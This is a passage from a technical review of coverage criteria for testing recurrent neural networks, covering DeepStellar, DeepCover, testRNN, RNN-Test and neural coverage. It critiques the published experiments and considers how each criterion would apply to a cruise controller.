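The search guided by states found 3.5 times as many failures as random testing on the GRU and nearly 40 times as many on the LSTM. Both guided searches found more than 100 times as many as DeepTest. This is the best evidence for the approach, since the searches had equal time and the same starting images.

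However, the results don't show that covering more transitions reveals more failures. Random testing covered more transitions than the state-guided search but found far fewer failures. The transition-guided search covered nearly all transitions but found about half as many failures as the state-guided search. State coverage doesn't explain the difference between the two guided searches either, because both reached 97.8% on the LSTM.

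The benefit may come from which images the tool keeps. The LSTM's machine has 632 states and 6,186 transitions, so a search for new states keeps fewer images than a search for new transitions, and those images may be more unusual and already close to failure. If so, coverage helps choose which images to alter next, but the final percentage is weak evidence of how thorough the testing was.

The failure counts should also be treated with some caution. All 87,596 failures on the LSTM descend from 100 digits, an average of 876 per digit, and Du and colleagues don't define what makes a failure "unique", so many could be versions of the same mistake. Random testing also found nine times as many failures on the GRU as on the LSTM, although the two networks are almost equally accurate. This unexplained gap accounts for most of the difference between "3.5 times" and "40 times".

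DeepCruiser's evidence on failures is weaker. Altered recordings tended to have more transcription errors when the cells they visited differed more from those visited by the originals. But heavier distortion would change both the hidden states and the transcript, so the correlation doesn't establish that reaching new states exposes faults.

### What the cells leave out

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the hidden state varies most, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety. Suppose one unit of a cruise controller is 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise, and emergencies make up 1% of the training steps. The unit's variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. A unit that follows the car's speed, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, has a variance of about 0.083, eight times as much. If three independent units follow speed, gap and acceleration in this way,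 a grid with k = 3 drops the emergency unit. An emergency state and a normal one then fall in the same cell whenever their other three values match, so tests of normal driving alone may cover that cell.

Trained networks develop this kind of imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed-forward network that had learned to compute two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It computed both perfectly, and both had the same role in its final layer, but in the layer before that the simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%. Features that are rare in the training data, as an emergency flag would probably be, also tend to account for less variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the study behind these results, a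 complex feature learned alongside three or four simple ones appeared only in the fifth or sixth principal component, so a grid with k = 3 would miss it.

DeepStellar also seems to record only half of the state that an LSTM passes from one step to the next. The digit-reading LSTM's parameter count matches a network with 128 units, which passes on 256 numbers at each step, 128 in the cell state and 128 in the output. The recorded state vectors have only 128 entries, so they can't include both. A controller could therefore have the same recorded state at two different times while its full state differs.

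The other big limit is that the basic criteria count only the states and transitions that occurred in training. A controller trained on careful driving may never have entered the hidden states that follow a near-collision. Testers especially want to reach those states, but a test that does so adds nothing to the coverage score.

Boundary coverage only partly fixes this. It counts new cells near the visited ones but none farther away, and nobody knows how many of the nearby cells the network can reach. For the digit-reading LSTM on the (3, 10) grid, adding 10,000 adversarial images to the original 100 covered 1.5% of the cells within three steps of the visited region. Six hours of transition-guided search covered 2%, and the other 98% may be unreachable or may be reachable but untested.

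None of DeepStellar's five criteria counts a new transition between two states that were both visited in training. For example, a cruise controller might always have coasted between braking and accelerating in training, but a test might send it directly from one to the other. Boundary coverage misses this because it counts only states that were not visited in training, and transition coverage misses it because it counts only transitions that were seen in training.

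### DeepCover: clusters in place of a grid

Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, argue that a fixed grid and principal component analysis can lose patterns that matter to how the network works. They instead group the recorded hidden states with k-means clustering and treat each cluster as an abstract state. The tester chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places their centers to reduce the total squared distance from each hidden state to its nearest center as far as it can. If a test produces a hidden state too far outside the outer clusters, the tool creates a new cluster.

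Clusters form where the data lie, so a few of them can replace thousands of grid cells. But clustering can still miss a rare emergency flag, because a unit that hardly varies adds little to the squared distances k-means uses. Du and colleagues had rejected k-means because it would take too much computation on the large hidden states of real speech recognizers. DeepCover doesn't show whether k-means is practical at that size, since its networks have recurrent layers of only 64 units. The networks classify MNIST digits or one-second recordings of eight words such as "stop" and "left".

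To compare the machines, Golshanrad and Faghih looked at the abstract state in which each training sequence ends. A machine's purity is the share of sequences whose predicted label is the most common one in their final state. For the LSTM that reads digits, DeepCover reached 93% purity with 25 states, and DeepStellar's grid reached 76% with 655. For the GRU, DeepCover reached 97% with 25 states, and the grid reached only 19% with 7. The GRU comparison is hardly fair to DeepStellar, because seven states can't separate ten digits and a finer grid would probably have done better. For the LSTM that reads spoken words, the grid reached 99% purity with 187,660 states, and DeepCover reached 93% with 25.

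All six of DeepCover's coverage criteria concern the states in which sequences end. Write S for all the states found in training, F for those in which a training sequence ended and F′ for those in which a test ended. Two of the criteria are

$$\text{BasicFSCov}=\frac{|F\cap F'|}{|F|},\qquad \text{NewFSCov}=\frac{|F'\setminus F|}{|S\setminus F|}.$$

The second criterion credits tests that end in states that training sequences passed through but never ended in. The other four count final states outside the known clusters, or pair each final state with the predicted label and sometimes weight the pairs. Focusing on the final state makes sense for a spoken word, which is labeled after it ends. A cruise controller acts at every step and a drive can end at any point, so its final state has no special meaning.

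Golshanrad and Faghih then examined whether the criteria identify regions where the network's accuracy is unusual. They generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each. For each criterion, they compared the network's accuracy on whole suites with its accuracy on only the inputs that reached the states or transitions the criterion targets. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to determine whether the difference was statistically significant. They did this for five networks and two ways of extracting the machine, for a total of ten cases.

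DeepStellar's basic transition coverage gave a statistically significant difference in all ten cases, and its basic state coverage did in five. Three of DeepCover's criteria, including NewFSCov, also gave significant differences in all ten. BasicFSCov is described as consistent in the paper's text, but was significant in only six cases in its tables. The test doesn't establish that suites with higher coverage find more faults, because a criterion would also pass if it targeted a region where the network makes fewer mistakes than usual. With 1,000 suites, even a small difference can be significant.

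The state machine was more useful for predicting individual errors. Golshanrad and Faghih trained a decision tree to predict from an input's trace whether the network would get that input wrong. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the tree assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct answer, ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 with DeepCover's machines and from 0.79 to 0.87 with DeepStellar's.

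Most of this came from the end of the trace. The tree got 78% of its information gain from one feature, the share of training sequences ending in the same state that had the same label. The number of such sequences added another 13%. New transitions contributed 5%, new states about 1% and the probability of the whole path less than 1%. So the tree mainly detects inputs that end up among training examples with a different label. A controller's actions don't have a label of this kind, and it isn't clear that the method would work without one.

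### State machines from game-playing policies

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted state machines from recurrent networks that control the players in six Atari games. They trained a second network to compress the hidden state into a short code whose entries are all –1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the hidden state from the code. They compressed the observations in the same way. Then they inserted these networks into the policy, so that it could remember only what the code preserved, and measured how well it still played. If the code had lost a flag that affected play, the score would probably drop. DeepStellar does not test its grid this way, because the network keeps running on its full hidden state.

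Koul and colleagues also merged codes that lead to the same behavior, which brings their states closer to the definition Kolen insisted on. For Pong, 3 memory states and 10 observations were enough for perfect play. A tester would have at most 30 combinations to cover, compared with more than a million states for a speech recognizer. In some games, the policy made no meaningful use of its memory, so covering its hidden states would have been wasted effort. Koul and colleagues wanted to explain the policies and didn't measure test coverage.

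## 2019 to 2022: covering LSTM gates, cell states and patterns over time

DeepCruiser and DeepStellar build state machines that leave out an LSTM's gates. Two tools from 2019, testRNN and RNN-Test, measure coverage directly from the LSTM's internal values, without a state machine. Their experiments used digits, text, speech, video and molecules, but not controllers.

### testRNN's three criteria

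Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) released the *testRNN* tool with criteria they called gate, cell and sequence coverage. These criteria became boundary, step-wise and temporal coverage in the full paper, which Huang and colleagues published online in June 2021.

All three begin by reducing the LSTM's vectors to single numbers. Write $P_t$ for the sum of the positive entries of the output $h_t$ and $N_t$ for the sum of the negative ones. For a layer of n units, the tool computes

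$$r_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_t(j),\qquad d_t=|P_t-P_{t-1}|+|N_t-N_{t-1}|,\qquad s_t=|P_t+N_t|.$$

The average forget gate value $r_t$ measures how much memory the LSTM keeps at step $t$, $d_t$ measures how much its output has changed since the previous step, and $s_t$ measures the overall size of the output. Huang and colleagues used these three numbers, but testers can also apply the criteria to other gates and to the cell state.

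Boundary coverage requires extreme values of $r_t$. The tool rescales $r_t$ so that the lowest value in training becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each step t then has two conditions to cover:

$$\hat r_t\ge\alpha_{\max}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat r_t\le\alpha_{\min}.$$

The experiments seem to have used only the upper condition, since the paper lists a threshold of 0.8 and no lower one. For a controller with a latch, the upper condition alone would require tests in which the network retains its memory but none in which it clears it, so a tester who cares about the reset would also need the lower condition.

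Step-wise coverage requires the change at each step, after the same kind of rescaling, to reach a threshold, $\hat d_t\ge\alpha_{SC}$, with $\alpha_{SC}=0.6$. In a network that reads film reviews, words such as "horrible" and "fun" cause larger changes than "movie" or "had".

### Turning a curve into a word

Temporal coverage concerns the shape of $s_t$ over many steps. It uses a method from *A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms* (Lin, Keogh and colleagues, 2003). The tool cuts the curve into $w$ segments of equal length and averages each one. It rescales the averages so that the training data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then replaces each average with a letter. With three letters, *a* stands for values below –0.43, *b* for values from –0.43 up to 0.43, and *c* for values of 0.43 or more. If the values follow a bell curve, each letter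 appears a third of the time.

Here is a run of ten steps with five segments, where the training mean is 3 and the standard deviation 2.

| Steps | Values of s | Average | Rescaled | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.0, 1.4 | 1.2 | –0.90 | a |
| 3–4 | 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | –0.50 | a |
| 5–6 | 5.0, 5.6 | 5.3 | 1.15 | c |
| 7–8 | 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.50 | c |
| 9–10 | 3.0, 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.05 | b |

This test covers the word aaccb, one of 3⁵ = 243 possible words, so coverage is 0.4%. A second test ending in 0.2 and 6.0 would produce the same last average and the same word, so the sudden jump would not increase temporal coverage.

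The number of words is the alphabet size raised to the power w, and it soon gets out of hand:

| Letters | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 3 | 243 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 9.8 million | about 95 trillion |

Huang and colleagues used three letters and five segments throughout, and looked at only part of each input. For handwritten digits, each segment covers about four rows of pixels. For film reviews, each segment covers 20 words, so a word such as "horrible" is only one of 20 in the average.

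To cover a missing word, the tool starts from a test that comes close. For example, the test above is 0.38 away from the word aaccc, because its last average is 0.05 and needs to be 0.43. The tool mutates the test, keeps the mutants that come closest and repeats until one covers the word. The 2019 version deliberately did not use the criteria as targets, for fear of what Huang and colleagues called "gaming against criteria".

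### What testRNN found

The full paper covers four networks. One processes images of handwritten digits row by row, one classifies film reviews as positive or negative, one labels human activities in videos, and one uses a molecule's written formula to predict how readily it dissolves in fat. A test fails if a small change to the input changes the network's classification. Huang and colleagues also counted failures for the molecule network, but its output is a number, and they did not explain what would count as a change of class.

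Boundary, step-wise and temporal coverage respond more to variety in the test inputs than neuron coverage does. With 5,000 tests made from images of a single digit, boundary coverage was 10%, step-wise coverage 43% and temporal coverage 38%. Using all ten digits raised these to 95%, 86% and 79%, while neuron coverage rose only from 93% to 100%. The three criteria also take longer to reach high coverage. When Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, ran the tool on an LSTM that classifies pictures of clothes, neuron coverage reached 100% within the first 1,000 tests, while boundary coverage was at 10% and step-wise coverage at 14%. After 10,000 tests, these had risen to 71% and 43%.

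Targeting coverage produced only a few more failures than random mutation. The table compares the two methods on 10,000 tests per network (2,000 for the molecule network), generated from 200 seeds.

| Network | Temporal coverage: random, targeted | Failures: random, targeted | Seeds with a failure: random, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 66%, 79% | 226, 244 | 18, 32 |
| Reviews | 77%, 82% | 308, 367 | 88, 97 |
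| Molecules | 91%, 95% | 812, 834 | 190, 194 |
| Videos | 31%, 66% | 3,613, 4,201 | 112, 156 |

The number of failures rose by 3% to 19%. The last column is more encouraging, at least for digits and videos, because failures from different seeds are less likely to be the same mistake repeated.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added ordinary altered inputs until coverage became hard to raise, then added adversarial examples, and coverage began to rise again. This is better evidence than a rise from adding adversarial examples to a test set without that first step, since more ordinary inputs would have added little coverage by then.

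They also tested a network with a backdoor, which an attacker had trained to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern of pixels appears in the image. Clean test images didn't increase coverage beyond what the training images had reached. Images with the pattern raised step-wise coverage from 18% to 25% for the digit 0 and from 18% to 21% for 6 and 9, and raised temporal coverage by two or three percentage points. Boundary coverage didn't change. The step-wise percentages are consistent with a list of 28 conditions, one for each row of the image. If so, the pattern added only one or two conditions per digit. Huang and colleagues conclude only that the criteria are sensitive to backdoor inputs, and that detecting those inputs would take something more refined.

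### Against DeepStellar

Huang and colleagues then ran testRNN and DeepStellar on the digit network, using each to generate 100,000 tests from 100 seeds. They reduced the tests to minimal sets, in which removing any test would lower coverage, and scored these sets on both tools' criteria. The last row of the table gives the scores for the 100 seeds alone.

| Tests | State | Transition | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
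|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testRNN, random | 78% | 63% | 57% | 67% | 70% |
| testRNN, targeted | 78% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepStellar, guided by states | 80% | 32% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| DeepStellar, guided by transitions | 82% | 63% | 10% | 24% | 20% |
| Seeds only | 45% | 11% | 14% | 38% | 24% |

They conclude that testRNN's tests achieve high coverage on DeepStellar's criteria, but that DeepStellar's tests do not achieve high coverage on testRNN's. The last row casts doubt on the second claim. The unmodified seeds score higher than either of DeepStellar's sets on all three of testRNN's criteria, so the reduction must have removed tests that would have added coverage. DeepStellar's full 100,000 tests probably covered a good deal more than the table suggests. Random mutation did as well on DeepStellar's criteria as the targeted search, so the first result does not show that testRNN's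 criteria helped.

The targeted search found 1,830 failures, random mutation 1,778 and DeepStellar's better search 1,661. These differences are small, especially given how much the counts depend on the setup. DeepStellar's state-guided search found slightly fewer failures than its transition-guided search in this comparison, but more than twice as many in Du and colleagues' own evaluation.

Huang and colleagues also report that testRNN's adversarial examples are more diverse than DeepStellar's, because they lie in more varied directions around the original image. The more likely cause is how the tools alter images. testRNN adds random noise, and two independent noise patterns over 784 pixels are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, whichever coverage criterion is used. DeepStellar instead applies changes such as small rotations.

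### RNN-Test: the largest unit and the fullest cell

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) objected in *RNN-Test* that DeepStellar and testRNN mainly look for abnormal values, using thresholds set from the training data. The two RNN-Test criteria need no training data.

Hidden state coverage counts a unit as covered at a given step if its output is the largest in its layer. In a language model, the largest values tend to decide which word comes next, so the idea is to give every unit a turn at deciding. For T steps, L layers and E units per layer, with inputs processed one at a time,

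$$\text{HSCov}=\frac{|\{(t,l,j): h_t^l(j)=\max_i h_t^l(i)\ \text{on at least one test}\}|}{T\,L\,E}.$$

Barring ties, a vector with E entries has one largest entry, so any single test scores 1/E and full coverage takes at least E tests. With 128 units, the first test scores 0.8% and full coverage takes at least 128 tests.

A more awkward problem is that two controllers with identical behavior can have different coverage on the same tests because their weights differ in sign. Reversing the sign of the weights that write to any LSTM unit's cell state, and of every weight that reads the unit's output, reverses the sign of that output without changing the network's behavior. A unit that outputs +0.9 in an emergency may be the largest in its layer, but it never will be if it outputs –0.9 instead.

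Cell state coverage divides the range of $\tanh(c)$, from –1 to 1, into five sections. For each section i,

$$\text{CSCov}_i=\frac{|\{(t,l,j): \tanh(c_t^l(j))\in \text{section } i\ \text{on at least one test}\}|}{T\,L\,E}.$$

Most cell states fall in the middle sections, so the tool targets the outer ones. It computes the gradient of the selected states with respect to the input and changes the input accordingly. In its default mode, it also tries to raise $h_{t-1}$ and $c_t$ while lowering $h_t$, to break the usual relationship between them.

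RNN-Test's main experiments used a language model, a spelling corrector and the speech recognizer DeepSpeech, none of which outputs a single class. The oracle was a worse performance score, such as a higher word error rate. The next table gives the share of inputs on which each kind of guidance succeeded when the tool used coverage alone, with random testing for comparison.

| Network | Random | Neuron coverage | Hidden state coverage | Cell state coverage |
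|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 100% | 0% | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 64.6% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DeepSpeech | 40.7% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

Guo and colleagues report a success or generation rate 4.17 to 97.22 percentage points higher than with neuron coverage, and both ends of that range come from cell state coverage. The upper end is less impressive than it looks because, for the language model, the rate counts only whether the tool produced an altered sentence, which random replacement always does. Neuron coverage, which treated each layer at each step as one neuron, scored 0%. This left 20 neurons for the whole model, and at most four inputs covered them all.

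The comparison with random testing is more informative. On DeepSpeech, hidden state coverage did no better than random changes. Cell state coverage did 14 percentage points better, but that is only about three recordings in a test set of 20. Guo and colleagues also found that higher coverage went with only slightly better results, or even worse ones, and they recommend using coverage to guide the search rather than as a score.

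### Each tool wins its own comparison

RNN-Test also reports beating testRNN, but the two results aren't directly comparable. On an LSTM that reads digits, RNN-Test found adversarial examples for 55.8% of 500 inputs with cell state coverage and 69.6% with hidden state coverage. Guo and colleagues didn't run testRNN on that network, and instead copied its published figure of 3.15% from a different one. That figure is the share of mutants that were failures, 63 out of 2,000, whereas RNN-Test follows the gradient toward a failure and produces one test for each input. The later journal version also reports beating DeepStellar on the language model, with a 16% higher generation rate and 54% to 58% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text.

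DeepStellar beat the older DeepTest, testRNN beat DeepStellar, and RNN-Test beat them both, each in an experiment that its own developers designed. These results don't establish a ranking, so the choice between the criteria has to depend more on what they measure.

### What each criterion would notice in a cruise controller

| Criterion | What a test must do to add coverage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
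| Boundary | make the LSTM keep or discard unusually much | one unit forgetting while the rest remember |
| Step-wise | cause a sudden change in total output | a slow build-up |
| Temporal | produce a new pattern over several segments | a brief event within a segment |
| Hidden state | make a different unit the largest | a unit that signals with negative values |
| Cell state | fill or empty a particular memory entry | anything beyond the point where tanh levels off |

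The weakness in the first row comes from averaging. Suppose one of 128 units stores the information that there is an obstacle ahead. Its forget gate is at 0.99 and the other 127 are at 0.9, so the average is 0.901. If that gate suddenly drops to 0, the controller loses the information, but the average only falls to 0.893. No sensible threshold would detect so small a change, even though the loss may be the most important event of the drive.

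Sums have the same defect. If one unit falls from 0.8 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 0.8, $d_t$ is exactly 0, even if the first unit means "brake" and the second "accelerate". In $s_t$, positive and negative entries cancel, so a layer full of strong opposing signals can look the same as an inactive one. Huang and colleagues argue that, with ideal settings, their criteria are stronger than DeepStellar's, but no choice of threshold or alphabet can recover the information lost in the sum. A tester could give each unit its own words, which for 128 units makes 31,104 items instead of 243, still a manageable number.

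RNN-Test avoids this by looking at units one at a time, but its cell state coverage handles integral windup poorly. In this fault, a running sum grows during a long hold and makes the car lunge afterwards. If the five sections are equally wide, the top one begins where the cell state is about 0.69. A short hold might bring the cell state to 2.5 and a one-minute hold might bring it to 300, but both values fall in the top section. After the release, with a forget gate of 0.9 and no new input, the first leaves the top section after 13 steps and the second after 58. At ten steps a second, the car would go on reacting to the old hold for 1.3 seconds after the short hold and 5.8 seconds after the long one.

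### Scales that depend on the training data

Because testRNN rescales everything by the training data, changing that data can change whether a test counts toward coverage. Suppose the one-step changes in a set of calm highway drives range from 0 to 2. Step-wise coverage then requires changes of at least 1.2. If the training data also includes one emergency stop with a change of 10, the threshold rises to 6. Tests of ordinary driving that met most of the coverage requirements before may then meet none of them.

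The scheme does have one advantage over DeepStellar's basic criteria, which do not count states that never occurred in training. In testRNN, a value above the training range still meets the upper threshold. But it adds no extra coverage for being out of range, and in temporal coverage a wildly abnormal segment gets the same c as one slightly above average.

The choice of letters also depends on the values following a normal distribution. Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2007) found in *Experiencing SAX* that most of their data fit this assumption but a small part did not. A poor fit only slows down their search for similar curves. In coverage testing, it makes some words much rarer than others, though all words count equally towards coverage. The fit can't be exact in testRNN because $s_t$ is an absolute value and so is never negative.

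testRNN departs from the original method in a way that suits controllers. Lin and colleagues rescale each curve by its own mean, which removes its overall level. With a mean taken from the training data, an output that stays high throughout becomes ccccc and one that stays low becomes aaaaa, so a latch that is on all the time doesn't look like one that is off.

### Runs without an end and outputs without a class

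Huang and colleagues justify patterns of limited length on the grounds that a recurrent network's input is always finite. However, unlike a digit image with its 28 rows, a drive has no fixed last step. Boundary and step-wise coverage define separate conditions for each time step, so on a long drive they have the same problems as unrolling. Removing the step numbers doesn't help much, because it reduces step-wise coverage to a single condition that one hard braking would permanently satisfy. A tester could instead define conditions by situation, such as one for each combination of speed and gap.

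Temporal coverage is easier to adapt. The tester can slide a window along the drive and record a word at every step, and Lin and colleagues designed their method for such streaming data. The window is hard to choose, however. With five letters of one second each, holding the latch for five seconds and holding it for a minute both give ccccc, so the tests can miss the windup fault. If the five letters span a minute, each averages 12 seconds of data, and a half-second alarm barely changes the average. One-second letters over a full minute would capture both the long hold and the alarm, but there would be 3⁶⁰ possible words, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

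The oracle also has to change, since a slightly different acceleration is usually harmless. RNN-Test's oracle, a drop in performance, applies to control more easily than a change of class does, but performance can drop without violating a safety rule. At 30 meters per second, the cruise control benchmark requires a gap of 52 meters, so a test that shrinks the gap from 62 meters to 58 makes performance worse but leaves the car safe.

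The search methods don't transfer equally well either. RNN-Test changes the input at a chosen step by following the gradient. In a closed loop, most of the later inputs come from the plant, so the tool would need gradients through a simulator of both cars, or could only alter sensor readings. testRNN's targeted search only needs to run a mutated input and measure how close it came to the coverage target, so it could mutate the speed profile of the car ahead and simulate the whole drive again.

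## 2019 to 2026: does higher coverage find more failures?

People who say that coverage works may mean that tests with higher coverage are more varied, that searching for inputs that raise coverage is a good way to find failures, or that a team with high coverage can stop testing. These claims need different evidence. Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, though researchers have since examined the same claims for reinforcement-learning policies and transformers.

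### Coverage or adversarial search?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offered a simple explanation for the early successes. Structural criteria divide a network's internal behavior into very fine pieces. In a preliminary study, the paper found adversarial examples almost everywhere in this space, whereas natural inputs were sparse. A tool that alters images to fool the network will therefore find failures wherever it searches, and these may be wrongly attributed to coverage rather than to the adversarial search.

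DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since its search found more disagreements without the coverage objective than with it. DeepStellar's results are harder to explain this way. Its guided searches found far more failures than random testing, even though they made ordinary changes such as small rotations and did not steer toward a wrong answer.

### The 2020 study

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard attacks, CW and PGD, which alter an image to make a network misclassify it. They added a term to each that rewards more even activity among the neurons in a layer, which tends to raise neuron coverage. By varying its weight from 0 to 100,000, they produced 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage. Every suite had 100 images, so suite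 size couldn't affect the comparison.

The study used eight feed-forward networks, six that classify images and two that compute a steering angle from a single camera image. For each of three qualities that good tests should have, it calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage. It called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Quality | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
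|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the outputs spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations between coverage and fooling the network (0.76 and 0.75) came from the same classifier under the CW attack. Under PGD, that classifier's correlations were –0.16 and –0.10. A larger classifier, ResNet56, had five correlations between 0.52 and 0.59, so coverage is related to failures in some networks. But a team testing a new network can't know in advance which pattern to expect.

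For the two steering networks, the correlations between coverage and failures ranged from –0.45 to 0.30. Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the steering angles into intervals of 2 degrees and counted an output in the wrong interval as a failure. A tiny change in angle can therefore count as a failure, even though the controller in a moving car might correct it at the next step.

An important weakness of the design is that the added term competes with the attack. On average, the attacks fooled the network 65% of the time when the term's weight was 0 and only 35% of the time when it was 100,000. An image can change only so much, and changes that activate more neurons may not help to fool the network. The study is therefore good evidence against maximizing neuron coverage during an attack, as Harel-Canada and colleagues warn, but weaker evidence about ordinary test suites that happen to differ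 in coverage.

### The 2022 replication

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended an earlier study by Yan and colleagues to find out whether tests that raise coverage are more useful for improving a network. They altered training images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept those that the network misclassified. Then they retrained networks either on the failures that raised coverage or on those that didn't.

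The two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven quality measures, most of which concerned how the network handles adversarial examples (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). This gives no support to the idea that coverage picks out the more useful failures, though it doesn't prove that the groups were equal. Adding coverage-raising failures in stages did not steadily improve quality as coverage rose. Attacks that follow the network's gradient also caused misclassifications significantly more often than the coverage-driven tool did.

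One result is better for the coverage-driven tool. Retraining the network on gradient attacks didn't repair the failures the tool had found, and tended to make the network worse on them. Retraining on the tool's failures didn't repair those found by the attacks either. The two methods evidently find different failures, which is a reason to use both.

Coverage may not have caused that difference, however. The tool can rotate and blur images, which the attacks can't, although Yang and colleagues got the same result when they restricted the tool to changes such as brightness and noise. The comparison also lacks a run of the same tool with coverage switched off, which might find the same failures through random alterations alone.

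### Do tests need to track adversarial examples?

Huang and colleagues, who developed testRNN, replied to the early doubts by arguing that a coverage criterion need not correlate strongly with adversarial examples, which are only one kind of failure. They want tests run on a limited budget to expose failures that are as diverse and natural as possible, because fixing those improves reliability in use the most. For a cruise controller, one drive in which the car fails to slow down after a reset may matter more than a thousand variations on one pattern of sensor noise.

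They distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from operational testing, which imitates typical use to build confidence. Coverage belongs to debug testing, but they want its tests to stay close to the inputs the network will receive in practice. They require tests to be natural as well as diverse because diversity alone is easy to achieve, for example by choosing inputs that are as far apart as possible.

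The reply is reasonable, but their evidence for it is thin. They propose three measures of diversity. One is coverage itself, so tests with higher coverage are more diverse by definition. Another is the number of classes among the tests. The third is how widely the altered inputs spread around the original. On that measure, testRNN did better than a gradient attack for both digit images they compared, and its changes were about half as large. But testRNN's random noise may explain the spread here, as in the comparison with DeepStellar, and small random changes to pixels don't necessarily make a natural image.

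Their comparison of random and targeted search is more informative, because both make the same kinds of changes. Targeting coverage produced failures farther from the original inputs than random search did for digits (an average distance of 1.50 against 1.18) and videos (1.25 against 1.03), but closer ones for film reviews. If distance from the original is a fair measure of naturalness, as Huang and colleagues treat it, targeting coverage made the failures less natural in two of the three networks.

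Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured naturalness and the spread of outputs, and higher coverage usually improved neither. This result counts against the same defense of neuron coverage, but not directly against testRNN's criteria, which measure other things.

To test the reply, researchers could run the same tool twice on one controller, with the same starting drives, kinds of alteration and number of simulated runs, but use coverage in only one search. Someone who didn't know which search had produced which failure would group the failures by cause, such as late braking, a latch that never releases or a lunge after a long hold. Recorded drives would provide a standard for naturalness. Engineers would then repair one copy of the controller using each set of failures and compare the two copies on new, realistic drives. The reply would have good support if coverage found more causes and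 led to a safer controller. If the copies did equally well, coverage would have added computing time without making the controller safer.

### Neural coverage: measuring neurons together

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, blamed the disappointing results on the design of the criteria. They argued that a threshold reduces a neuron's output to on or off, and that counting neurons one at a time ignores how they interact. Their alternative, neural coverage (NLC), appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. It uses no thresholds and measures how much the outputs in each layer vary, separately and together.

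Write $o_i$ for the output of neuron i, E for the average over the tests, and $m_l$ for the number of neurons in layer l. The covariance of two neurons in the same layer, and NLC itself, are

$$c_{ij}=E\big[(o_i-E[o_i])(o_j-E[o_j])\big],\qquad \text{NLC}=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j}|c_{ij}|.$$

The covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so tests that spread the outputs more widely tend to give a higher score.

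NLC worked well for guiding search. The table shows results for ResNet50, an image classifier trained on small color photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Search | Altered images kept | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 4,730 (47%) |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 (59%) |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 | 0 |
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 (87%) |

Search guided by neuron coverage had a higher failure rate than random search but found far fewer failures, because few images raised neuron coverage. Search guided by NLC beat random search on both measures. The comparison is not quite even, because in each round a guided search could try up to 50 alterations until one was acceptable, while random search kept the first. But Yuan and colleagues didn't limit how much random search could change an image, which gave it an advantage too.

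They also tried NLC on one recurrent network, an LSTM that classifies film reviews. They unrolled it and treated each step as a separate layer. To see whether NLC reflects diversity, they compared the ordinary test set of 17,500 reviews with two artificial sets, made by shuffling the words of just 100 reviews to produce 17,500 texts in one set and 175,000 in the other. They assumed that the ordinary set was the most diverse, and NLC scored it highest, at 1,280, compared with 133 for the larger artificial set and 11 for the smaller. Most older criteria scored the larger artificial set highest, which suggests that those criteria depend more on the number of tests than on their variety.

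The assumption behind this comparison is doubtful for a network with memory, because reordering the same words can take an LSTM into new hidden states. In a controller with a latch, the order of alarms and resets matters, so a good criterion might count two orderings of the same inputs as different tests.

### Does NLC qualify as coverage?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't really a coverage criterion, because it lacks three properties that programmers take for granted:

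- Monotonicity: adding a test never lowers coverage.
- Order independence: the same tests give the same coverage in any order.
- Boundedness: coverage has a known maximum, such as 100%.

Their example of the first problem uses only one neuron. If two tests give outputs of +10 and –10, the average is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and –5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, so the extra tests lower the score by more than a third.

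Yuan and colleagues had noticed that variance can fall, so they update the score only when the variance rises. This keeps the score from falling, but the same tests can now score differently depending on their order. If the tests with outputs of ±10 come first, the score is 100, and the tool ignores the ±5 pair. If the ±5 pair comes first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other pair arrives.

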